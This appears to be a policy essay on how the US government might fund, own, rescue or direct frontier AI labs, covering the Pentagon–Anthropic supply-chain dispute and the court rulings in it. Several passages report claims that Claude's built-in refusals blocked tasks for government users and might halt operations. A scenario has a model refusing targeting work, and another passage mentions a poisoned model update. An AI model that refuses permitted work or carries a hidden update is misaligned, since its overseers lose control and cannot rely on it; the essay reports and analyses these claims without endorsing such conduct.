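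If a lab's civilian revenue fell 90%, the government could become its dominant customer much more easily, because $6.8 billion a year would then make up half of the lab's income (last column of the table). But the government would still have to find that money during a slump, and Congress has so far been reluctant to add AI spending even while the industry is booming. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that without the reconciliation money the department would have to make trade-offs, and that it might buy cheap autonomous weapons in place of some traditional ones. That choice would benefit drone makers more than the labs.

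### If the best models were too dangerous to sell

Suppose a lab trains a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and either the lab or the government decides that the public should not have it. Military and intelligence agencies may want the model for that ability. The model cost the lab as much to train as any other would, but the lab can sell it to only a few buyers. Civilian customers have to keep using an older model, and some will leave if a competitor offers a better one. The lab's military revenue therefore rises as its civilian revenue falls.

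If restrictions cost Anthropic half of its civilian revenue, for example, and governments paid $10 billion a year for the restricted model, the military share of its revenue would be about 23%. That is well below the share of Lockheed Martin's revenue that comes from the US government. But Anthropic's military share could keep rising if each new model were also too dangerous to release to the public and older models lost their value.

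The government's bargaining power would also change. Lauren Dailey, who worked on contracts at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, said in 2021 that the department was "not even an important minority buyer" there. But it is the only American buyer of many missiles, so it can largely set the terms. A model restricted to government use would be sold more like a missile. The government could offer much less than civilian customers would have paid, because the lab would have no other buyer. The lab could then refuse to train another model for the government without payment in advance, much as Bethlehem Steel refused to pay for large war plants in 1940.

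This would happen only if the restrictions were strict and lasting. The limits on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 were temporary. A lab might be able to sell a restricted model to approved companies, such as banks and software makers that need to find flaws in their own systems. It could also use the model internally to write software and improve the products it can still sell to everyone. The number of approved civilian buyers would probably matter more than the size of any military contract.

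The effect of the rules would also depend on whether they covered every lab. If only one company withheld its best model, its competitors would take its customers and could sell the government something similar. A permit law that applied to every company could push all the labs toward government customers at once.

### Computers that the state owns

The AI Arsenal would give the Pentagon a large supply of government-owned compute (data centers and AI chips that belong to the state) but no share in any lab. Its $29.5 billion is close to the roughly $35 billion of debt that finances the Google chips Anthropic leases. Anthropic also uses other suppliers, but the project would still be large by industry standards.

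The easiest way to use these machines would be to run models that the labs have already trained. The Pentagon would still pay for a license, but it could run a copy of the model on its own computers and not depend on the company's servers or a cloud provider. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models this way. The Pentagon could also use openly released models.

Training a new frontier model would be much harder. The Pentagon mentions a "strategic training core" in its budget request, so it wants to do some training itself. But it would need researchers as well as chips, and most of the people with the right experience work for the labs. If it hired a company to run the project, as the government does at its nuclear laboratories, it might own the finished model but would still rely on the company's staff.

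The Pentagon would also need money every year for electricity, staff and new chips, and reconciliation is a poor way to provide it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* points out that the temporary spending bills Congress passes when it misses its deadline do not extend programs funded through reconciliation. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation package, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money. One part of the AI infrastructure plan, a $4.2 billion purchase of equipment, had no ordinary funding in the request, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

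The Army is trying a cheaper approach. In November 2026 it offered to lease land at nine bases to developers who would build commercial data centers along with power plants to run them (Wilkins 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). The Army would not own the chips. In Congress, the Senate's draft authorization bill would order the Pentagon to plan for private data centers on its bases, while the House spending bill would require scrutiny of them (Picon 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

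Owning the computers would also make it easier for the Pentagon to change suppliers, because the same machines could run models from several companies. Michael said after the dispute with Anthropic that the department would always have two or three AI providers. A government that can replace one lab's model with another's has less reason to buy a lab. But owning data centers would not give the government exclusive access to the best model. It would still need power over the labs to get that.

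## Could the state become the labs' lender or shareholder?

The US government already lends to companies it considers important for defense, and in 2025 it began buying shares in them too. It now holds stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California. No frontier lab has announced selling or giving shares to the government. But OpenAI has offered some, and a lab that could no longer pay for its data centers might have to accept whatever terms the government set.

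### The Pentagon's investment tools

The Pentagon's lender is the Office of Strategic Capital, founded in 2022. Congress authorized up to $200 billion of lending in 2025, but the office cannot simply hand that out. For each loan, a federal agency has to set aside money from Congress to cover the loss it expects, known as the credit subsidy. The Department of War asked for $20 billion of subsidy for fiscal 2027. The most it can lend is

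lending = subsidy ÷ expected loss rate,

so it could reach $200 billion only if expected losses averaged 10%. At that rate, a loan of $35 billion, about the size of the debt behind the Google chips that Anthropic leases, would use up $3.5 billion of the subsidy. If officials expected to lose 30%, the same loan would use up $10.5 billion, more than half. The $20 billion was part of the reconciliation request that Congress had not passed by late November.

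The Pentagon can use money for Defense Production Act purchases to make loans, or promise to buy a factory's future output so that the company can borrow from a bank to build the factory. The president must first find that the product is essential to national defense and that industry would not supply it in time without help. The Pentagon requested $23.6 billion for these purchases, intended mainly for missiles, metalworking, microelectronics and batteries, and another $6.4 billion for minerals.

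The Pentagon wants $1 billion to start the proposed National Security Investment Fund. It says it will not ask for more, because the fund would be financed by its returns and by proceeds from government assets. The planned investments include "artificial intelligence (AI) hardware". At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, $1 billion would buy about 0.1% of the company.

The Economic Defense Unit would coordinate the other tools. Its $189 million budget pays for the organization itself and is far too small for major investments. The Pentagon calls taking ownership stakes and funding new factories the unit's "primary 'build and own' function", but the money would come from the investment fund, the Defense Production Act and a program for strengthening defense suppliers.

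| Tool | Requested for 2027 | What it provides | Could it reach a frontier lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Strategic Capital | $20 billion of subsidy | Loans | Probably for chips and other equipment; less clearly for training a model |
| Defense Production Act purchases | $23.6 billion, plus $6.4 billion for minerals | Loans, purchase commitments, investments | Yes, if the president found the lab's product essential to defense |
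| National Security Investment Fund | $1 billion | Shares and other investments | Its list covers AI hardware and does not mention models |
| Economic Defense Unit | $189 million | Coordination | Only through the other tools |

The Defense Production Act looks like the best legal route for financing a lab, because it lets the president designate a technology as critical to defense. The Office of Strategic Capital has more lending power, but Congress limited it to a list of eligible technologies. The original list included edge computing and several kinds of chip manufacturing, but not AI models as such. In practice, it would be simpler to lend to the data center's owner.

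### What the government got from Intel and MP Materials

The MP Materials deal of July 2025 combined several of these tools. The Pentagon agreed to pay $400 million for preferred stock that it could convert into ordinary shares at $30.03 each. It also received a warrant, which is a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. Together, the stock and warrant could give it about 15% of the company and make it the largest shareholder. The Pentagon also guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main rare-earth product for ten years, and promised to ensure buyers for all the magnets from a planned factory for the same period. The Office of Strategic Capital then lent the company $150 million.

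MP Materials stayed under its own management, but its new factory depends on the Pentagon's purchase commitment. That commitment gives the Pentagon more influence over the company than its shareholding alone would.

The government bought 433.3 million Intel shares in August 2025 at $20.47 each, using $8.9 billion in grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid out. This gave it almost 10% of the company, but no board seat or special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The government therefore has some protection against a sale of the factories but little say in how Intel runs them.

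*Wind of change*, by the newsletter author betterthanrandom, reports that Intel later traded at around $120 a share, which would put the government's paper gain at about $43 billion. President Trump said that he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026).

The government could not easily repeat the Intel deal with an AI lab. It needed no new money for its Intel shares because it paid with grants the company was already waiting for, and the frontier labs are owed no comparable payments. Ten percent of Anthropic at its May valuation would cost $96.5 billion, nearly eleven times what the government paid for its Intel shares.

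A golden share would cost the government much less than buying a tenth of a lab's stock. It gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, regardless of how much of the company the holder owns. US Steel gave the government one to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The government can use it to block plant closures and some other decisions, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. A golden share in a lab could let the government veto moving the lab's models abroad or selling the company to a foreign buyer.

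### Proposals for a public stake in the labs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to Trump in early 2025 that the government hold shares in AI companies, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. By June 2026, officials were discussing a version in which labs would give up the shares voluntarily and the government might use the returns to pay every household a dividend.

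On June 5 Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Trump said all the major companies would attend a meeting about it that week. No one had scheduled the meeting, and some companies had heard nothing about the idea, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

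Trump's officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in "Trump Accounts", the government's savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Semafor reported in mid-June that the officials had not decided and that executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

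OpenAI's proposal became more specific in July, when the company discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware (*OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). The plan may need an act of Congress. A person familiar with the talks told Axios they were "very preliminary" (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026).

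An unnamed source said in The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* that Anthropic had not discussed giving the government a stake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has preferred to talk about taxes, writing in a June essay that taxes on AI companies or capital gains could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. But Anthropic has not ruled out public shareholding. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's policy framework lists sovereign wealth funds and shared equity among the options if unemployment reaches an "unprecedented" level.

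A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. That is ten times the share that OpenAI offered. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions that harm the public. The president would nominate the members from names supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

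Sanders estimates that the fund could pay out 5% of its value each year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. But the fund could not sell any shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Many AI companies do not make a profit, and $350 billion is several times Anthropic's annual revenue. Sanders acknowledged the problem when asked, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Owning half the shares also might not give the commission half the votes. Anthropic's co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote through a single share, so the commission could still be outvoted unless the law overrode that arrangement.

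The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take full ownership of the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country cannot leave to oligarchs (Ackerman, 2026). Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so a few days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, where he suggests giving the owners "$20 and bus fare" (Ackerman, 2026). The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, so that offer is more a slogan than a workable legal plan.

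None of these proposals has become law, and no lab has publicly agreed to hand over shares. According to Roll Call, the Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. The Democratic takeover in January makes a hearing more likely, but Trump could still veto the bill. Many members of his party dislike government shareholding, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). OpenAI could offer its 5% without waiting for the other labs, though the legal obstacle would remain.

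### Is this about wealth or defense?

The main purpose of the June and July proposals was to share the profits of AI and make the industry more popular. Trump said that if Americans benefited from AI's success, "they're going to like it better". A fund with that purpose needs shares that rise in value or pay dividends, but not a say over which models the army uses.

The defense argument is about control rather than a fund that pays dividends. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warned in March 2026 that if Silicon Valley took away people's office jobs and refused to help the military, the government would nationalize its technology. That month Altman said it might be better if the government ran the project to build AGI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

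The two purposes can conflict. If the government thought a new model was too dangerous to release, restricting it would serve national security but could reduce the value of the public's shares. Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a vested interest in whether OpenAI could release a model. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that officials might become less willing to enforce safety rules against a company they partly owned.

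OpenAI may also want a government shareholder for protection. An industry source told the Washington Examiner that OpenAI wanted enough public support to ensure it did not "go belly up". Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the labs want insurance against losses, regulation and Chinese competition. These are outsiders' guesses, but whatever Altman intended, a government that had promised every household a dividend from AI would find it harder to let the companies fail.

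Sanders tried to guard against this by barring his fund from bailing out AI companies. The ban would not stop a later Congress from rescuing them with other money, as Congress did for an aircraft maker in 1971.

### Rolls-Royce and Lockheed in 1971

In 1968 the British company Rolls-Royce agreed to develop the RB211 engine for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner. The price was fixed, but the engine was much harder to build than the company had expected. By late 1970 Rolls-Royce thought that development would cost about £170 million, nearly double its original estimate, and that each engine would cost more to make than Lockheed had agreed to pay.

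The British government had already promised £47 million toward development, and in November 1970 it offered another £42 million, subject to a review by accountants. Rolls-Royce still went into receivership on February 4, 1971, which put its property in the hands of an official acting for its creditors. This left Lockheed without an engine for its airliner.

Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to power the year before promising not to rescue "lame ducks", but it nationalized Rolls-Royce's engine business within weeks of the company's collapse. Ministers said they had to protect national defense, joint projects with other countries, and the many air forces and airlines that used its engines. The state bought the assets it wanted from the receiver rather than the company's shares, so it did not inherit the ruinous contract with Lockheed. It agreed to continue the RB211 only if Lockheed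 paid more for each engine and could show that it would survive.

That was in doubt because Lockheed had lost heavily on military work, especially the C-5 transport plane, and had borrowed $400 million from 24 banks. The banks would lend more only if the US government guaranteed the loans, so that taxpayers would repay them if Lockheed could not. In August 1971, Congress authorized guarantees of up to $250 million. The House approved the bill by three votes and the Senate by one.

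The government got no shares in Lockheed. The treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission made up the board that supervised the guarantee. Lockheed could pay no dividends while the guaranteed loans were outstanding. Government auditors could inspect its books, and the board had to demand new managers if it found that imprudent management had caused the trouble. Lockheed paid off the guaranteed loans by 1977, and the Treasury profited from the fees.

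Both governments disliked state ownership, so political outlook does not explain why Britain nationalized Rolls-Royce while the United States guaranteed loans to Lockheed. Heath's ministers had already tried subsidies, and Rolls-Royce was bankrupt. It was also Britain's only large maker of aircraft engines, and the Royal Air Force could not do without it. Private banks were still willing to lend to Lockheed if the government took the risk. The Pentagon had no military need for the TriStar. It did need Lockheed's missiles and military planes, but it could have kept buying them while a bankruptcy court reorganized the company. Congress was mainly worried about jobs, suppliers and the airlines that had paid for planes in advance.

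Receivership let the British state keep Rolls-Royce's factories and drop the engine contract. A guarantee would have left the company losing money on every engine. Lockheed, by contrast, could repay its loans if it survived long enough to deliver its planes.

### A lab that cannot refinance

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company hoped for help from banks, private equity and perhaps a federal "backstop", a government promise to cover losses, which would make its data centers cheaper to finance. The reaction was hostile, and later that day Friar said that the word had confused her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee. Sacks, who was still in the White House, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and if one failed, others would take its place.

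Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not want guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees with the government, but for building chip factories in the United States. Reuters' *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports* (2026) also mentions the loan guarantee discussions. A guarantee to a chip factory still helps the labs, because it makes chips cheaper or more plentiful for them even if no lab takes out the loan.

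OpenAI has committed more than $1.4 trillion to data centers and expected to lose about $14 billion in 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. A company in that position needs investors to keep believing in its growth. The Bank of England warned in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular because the same few companies are often one another's suppliers, customers, lenders and shareholders. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

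Suppose a lab's growth stalls and its lenders refuse to renew its loans. The lab cuts its training runs, then misses payments on its computing contracts. The firms that built data centers for it had borrowed against those payments, so they struggle to repay their own debts, and a chip company that guaranteed some of the borrowing has to pay. By this point the government is dealing with much more than one lab, because pension funds and insurers hold the bonds and half-built data centers have no tenant.

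The government would have several choices.

- It could do nothing. The lab would go to a bankruptcy court, which can let a company keep operating while it escapes contracts it cannot afford. A richer competitor might buy the models and hire the staff. In Anthropic's case, Google and Amazon would have their own large stakes to protect.
- It could guarantee loans, as it did for Lockheed, either to the lab or to the owners of its data centers.
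- It could put in money in exchange for shares.
- It could buy the models and equipment out of bankruptcy and leave most of the contracts behind, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders recommend something close to the last option. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that the companies' work could be valuable to the public even if it never rewarded shareholders. Under their proposal, new national laboratories overseen by Congress would develop the models, and local or regional utilities would run the computing. Executives and investors would get no generous exit, and researchers would earn civil service pay.

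The prediction of failure is based on the idea that models lose their value within months and that cheaper open models do nearly the same work. Anthropic's rapid growth and its November share sale make it look much less likely to need a rescue soon than it did in August. OpenAI's position is harder to judge while its filing remains confidential.

The pay plan is also a serious weakness. Schneier and Sanders accept that staff who want more money could go to the remaining private labs. But if only one lab failed, its competitors would be hiring, and the state might end up with an aging model and few of the people who could build the next one. The plan would make more sense if the whole industry collapsed at once and researchers had no better offers.

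If a frontier lab were failing, the US government would be more likely to guarantee its loans, as it did for Lockheed, than to take it over, as Britain did with its only major engine maker. The United States has several frontier labs, so officials could let a failed lab's customers move to its rivals. The Pentagon has also said it will keep two or three AI suppliers. Government ownership would become more likely if the military relied on the failing lab's model and nobody else could match it, or if the only willing buyer was foreign.

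Any guarantee would have to be much larger than Lockheed's, which was worth only about $2 billion in today's money. It would also have to come faster, because Congress took six months after the Rolls-Royce failure to approve help for Lockheed, and a lab that cannot pay for computing could lose its customers in weeks. The Federal Reserve cannot make an emergency loan to a single company, because since 2010 such lending has had to be open to a broad group of borrowers. That leaves the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which can lend without a new vote in Congress as long as it has enough subsidy money and the loan fits its rules. A rescue of a lab might therefore begin at the Pentagon even without a particular military need for it.

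### How much control would each role bring?

A lender's control comes mostly from the loan contract. The government could require a lab to report regularly and to ask before taking on more debt, signing another large computing deal or moving its models abroad. These terms would give the government little control while the lab was making its payments comfortably, but if the lab came close to missing one, the government could ask for much more in return for extra time. Parliament used the East India Company's need for a loan in this way in 1773.

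A lender to an AI lab might have to rely on such terms more than most lenders do. A bank that lends against an office building can usually sell the building if the borrower defaults, but chips and AI models lose value much faster. The government would have even less control over the lab if it lent to a separate company that owned the data center. It could repossess the computers but could not tell the lab which models to release.

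A minority shareholder's control depends on the rights attached to its shares, so a single share in US Steel can give the government more power than almost 10% of Intel. In 1914 Britain took a majority stake in Anglo-Persian Oil and a veto, then promised not to interfere in its ordinary business. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would give the government few powers unless the agreement added some, particularly if a fund held the shares and used them only to pay dividends.

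But the federal government can also restrict exports and cancel contracts, which gives it more influence than an ordinary small shareholder. A former White House aide told the Washington Examiner that AI executives had to "play ball" or Trump could "turn off the money". A lab might therefore listen carefully to the government even if it held only 5% of the shares and had no formal right to give orders. The government would have most of that influence without the shares, though, so the stake would add little.

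The government can demand the most from a company when rescuing it, because the company has no other offer. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, and the government took a 79.9% stake as a condition of the loan. AIG's former chief executive sued on behalf of shareholders. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no legal authority to demand the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan and left its owners with nothing. An appeals court later dismissed the claim on other grounds. Congress could avoid a similar dispute by writing the government's right to shares, board seats or vetoes into a rescue law.

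How the state rescued a lab would also affect how long it kept control. Federal supervision of Lockheed ended six years after Congress approved the loan guarantee, once the company had repaid the loans. The British government owned Rolls-Royce until 1987, and when it sold the company, it kept a special share that limited foreign control.

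## Can the state direct a lab without owning it?

The US government owns no part of Anthropic, but in February 2026 it tried to dictate the terms on which the military could use the lab's models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon shut it out of military work, and two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal. In June the government also got Anthropic to temporarily restrict access to its Fable 5 model.

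### Two uses that Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon later gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. National security users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial product. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but their terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

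These two limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the model was running on military systems.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI website, with the Pentagon, which asked it to permit "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI. The phrase covers a great deal. No American law bans autonomous weapons, for example, although Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

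Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI now makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

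Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, saw the limits as a threat to military operations. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

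### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and the military's contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treated it as an essential supplier.

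Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally made two designations under different procurement laws, and the Pentagon then told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

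The order to contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its Pentagon agreement. The company estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's $200 million ceiling. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The share of a lab's revenue that comes from the military therefore understates the government's leverage, because many of the lab's civilian customers also sell to the military.

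The government kept dealing with Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. Amodei discussed it with White House officials, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

### Why two courts disagreed

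On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. Lin, in San Francisco, heard the challenge to the designation under Section 3252, an older military procurement law, and to Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She temporarily blocked all three on March 26. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined on April 8 to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

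Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. The appeals court ruled against it on September 25, by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Designation reviewed | Under Section 3252 | Under the 2018 act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Other measures reviewed | The federal ban and the order to contractors | None |
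| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, it got prompt notice and a fair chance to object |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. Lin reasoned that Section 3252 targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier openly insisting on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Once it was clear that the company had no access to deployed models, the Pentagon argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future update. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

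The 2018 act does not require an adversary, so the appeals court could focus on how Claude behaves rather than on what Anthropic intends. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). At the May hearing, his colleague Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

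The courts also disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the laws cannot explain that disagreement. Lin pointed to Hegseth's public attack on Anthropic's "arrogance" and to a Pentagon memo that complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon was reacting to a refused contract term and not to the company's views on regulating AI. Lin was, however, judging more extreme measures. The president had banned Anthropic's products even from the housing and health agencies, which is hard to explain as a concern about military equipment, and the government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

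The best argument for the Pentagon is that elected leaders should decide how the country fights. Joel Thayer, in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they have no such power over Amodei. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it does not explain why a contractor should stop using Claude for its payroll.

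Anthropic's best argument is that it refused a sale but didn't sabotage anything. The Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement rules, with the company's help. If an honest refusal is enough to make a supplier a security risk, any contractor that argues with the Pentagon could face the same treatment. In its October 13 petition asking all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, Anthropic warns of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

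The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but under Lin's ruling it cannot punish those contractors for using Claude elsewhere.

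### What could the Defense Production Act force a lab to do?

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether that use would have been legal. The act gives the president three main groups of powers (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). Title I lets him require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. Title III covers the loans, purchases and investments through which the government might finance a lab. Title VII includes definitions and voluntary agreements with industry. The Biden administration used the act to make AI companies report their safety tests (Boak, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, 2024), but Trump revoked the order behind that requirement in January 2025.

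Hegseth would have needed Title I of the Defense Production Act. Before using it, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. This test suits steel better than Claude, because Anthropic can give the Pentagon a copy of the model without taking it away from civilian customers. The computing power needed to run Claude is scarcer, but the Pentagon wanted different terms rather than priority access. Courts usually defer to a president on what defense requires, so a weak finding might still survive.

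It is less clear that the government could use a priority order to change Anthropic's terms. In the Pentagon's favor, Anthropic already supplied Claude Gov, and removing two sentences from a contract would take no engineering. But the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. The dispute would be over whether a ban on certain uses is a term of sale, like a payment deadline, or an attempt to control the customer.

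Forcing Anthropic to change the model itself would be harder still. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes a scenario in which the Pentagon gets Claude without the disputed terms but finds that the model refuses to help choose targets or sort intercepted emails that might be Americans'. Training built these refusals into the model. The Pentagon asks for an equally capable version without them, and Anthropic replies that it has no such product.

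The government and Anthropic could argue for months about whether the company had complied with an order to retrain a model, because nobody can specify how the retrained model will behave in every situation. An order for steel plate is easier to check, since the army can specify the thickness and measure it. A lab might also claim that the government was compelling its speech by deciding what its model says, and courts have not settled that question either.

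Congress has been deciding how much of the Defense Production Act to keep. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap law signed that month keeps most of the government funded until December 11. In late October the administration was still steering money under the act to energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). That spending does not show that the president can still issue new priority orders. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that when the act lapsed in 2025, agencies could carry out existing priority contracts but could not sign new ones.

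A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew the act for five years and narrow Title I. The president could use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would be a modest limit, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. But it would require a public declaration, and a secretary can give a company a private ultimatum without one.

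Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Trump has used the law for natural gas. He also used it in June to rebuild weapons stocks after the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). That use is much closer to what Congress intended in 1950. Paying companies that want the money is legally much easier than giving orders to one that objects.

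### Could the president simply seize a lab?

A president who wanted to take over a lab would need authority from Congress or the Constitution. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, arguing that a shutdown would endanger the troops. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three, because no law authorized the seizure and his powers as commander in chief did not cover it.

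Congress had given Truman some powers to take property, including in the Defense Production Act, but he had not used the procedures they required. Congress let the act's requisition power expire the next year, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president who relied on the act to seize a lab today would have less legal authority than Truman had. Woodrow Wilson, by contrast, took the railroads under a specific law.

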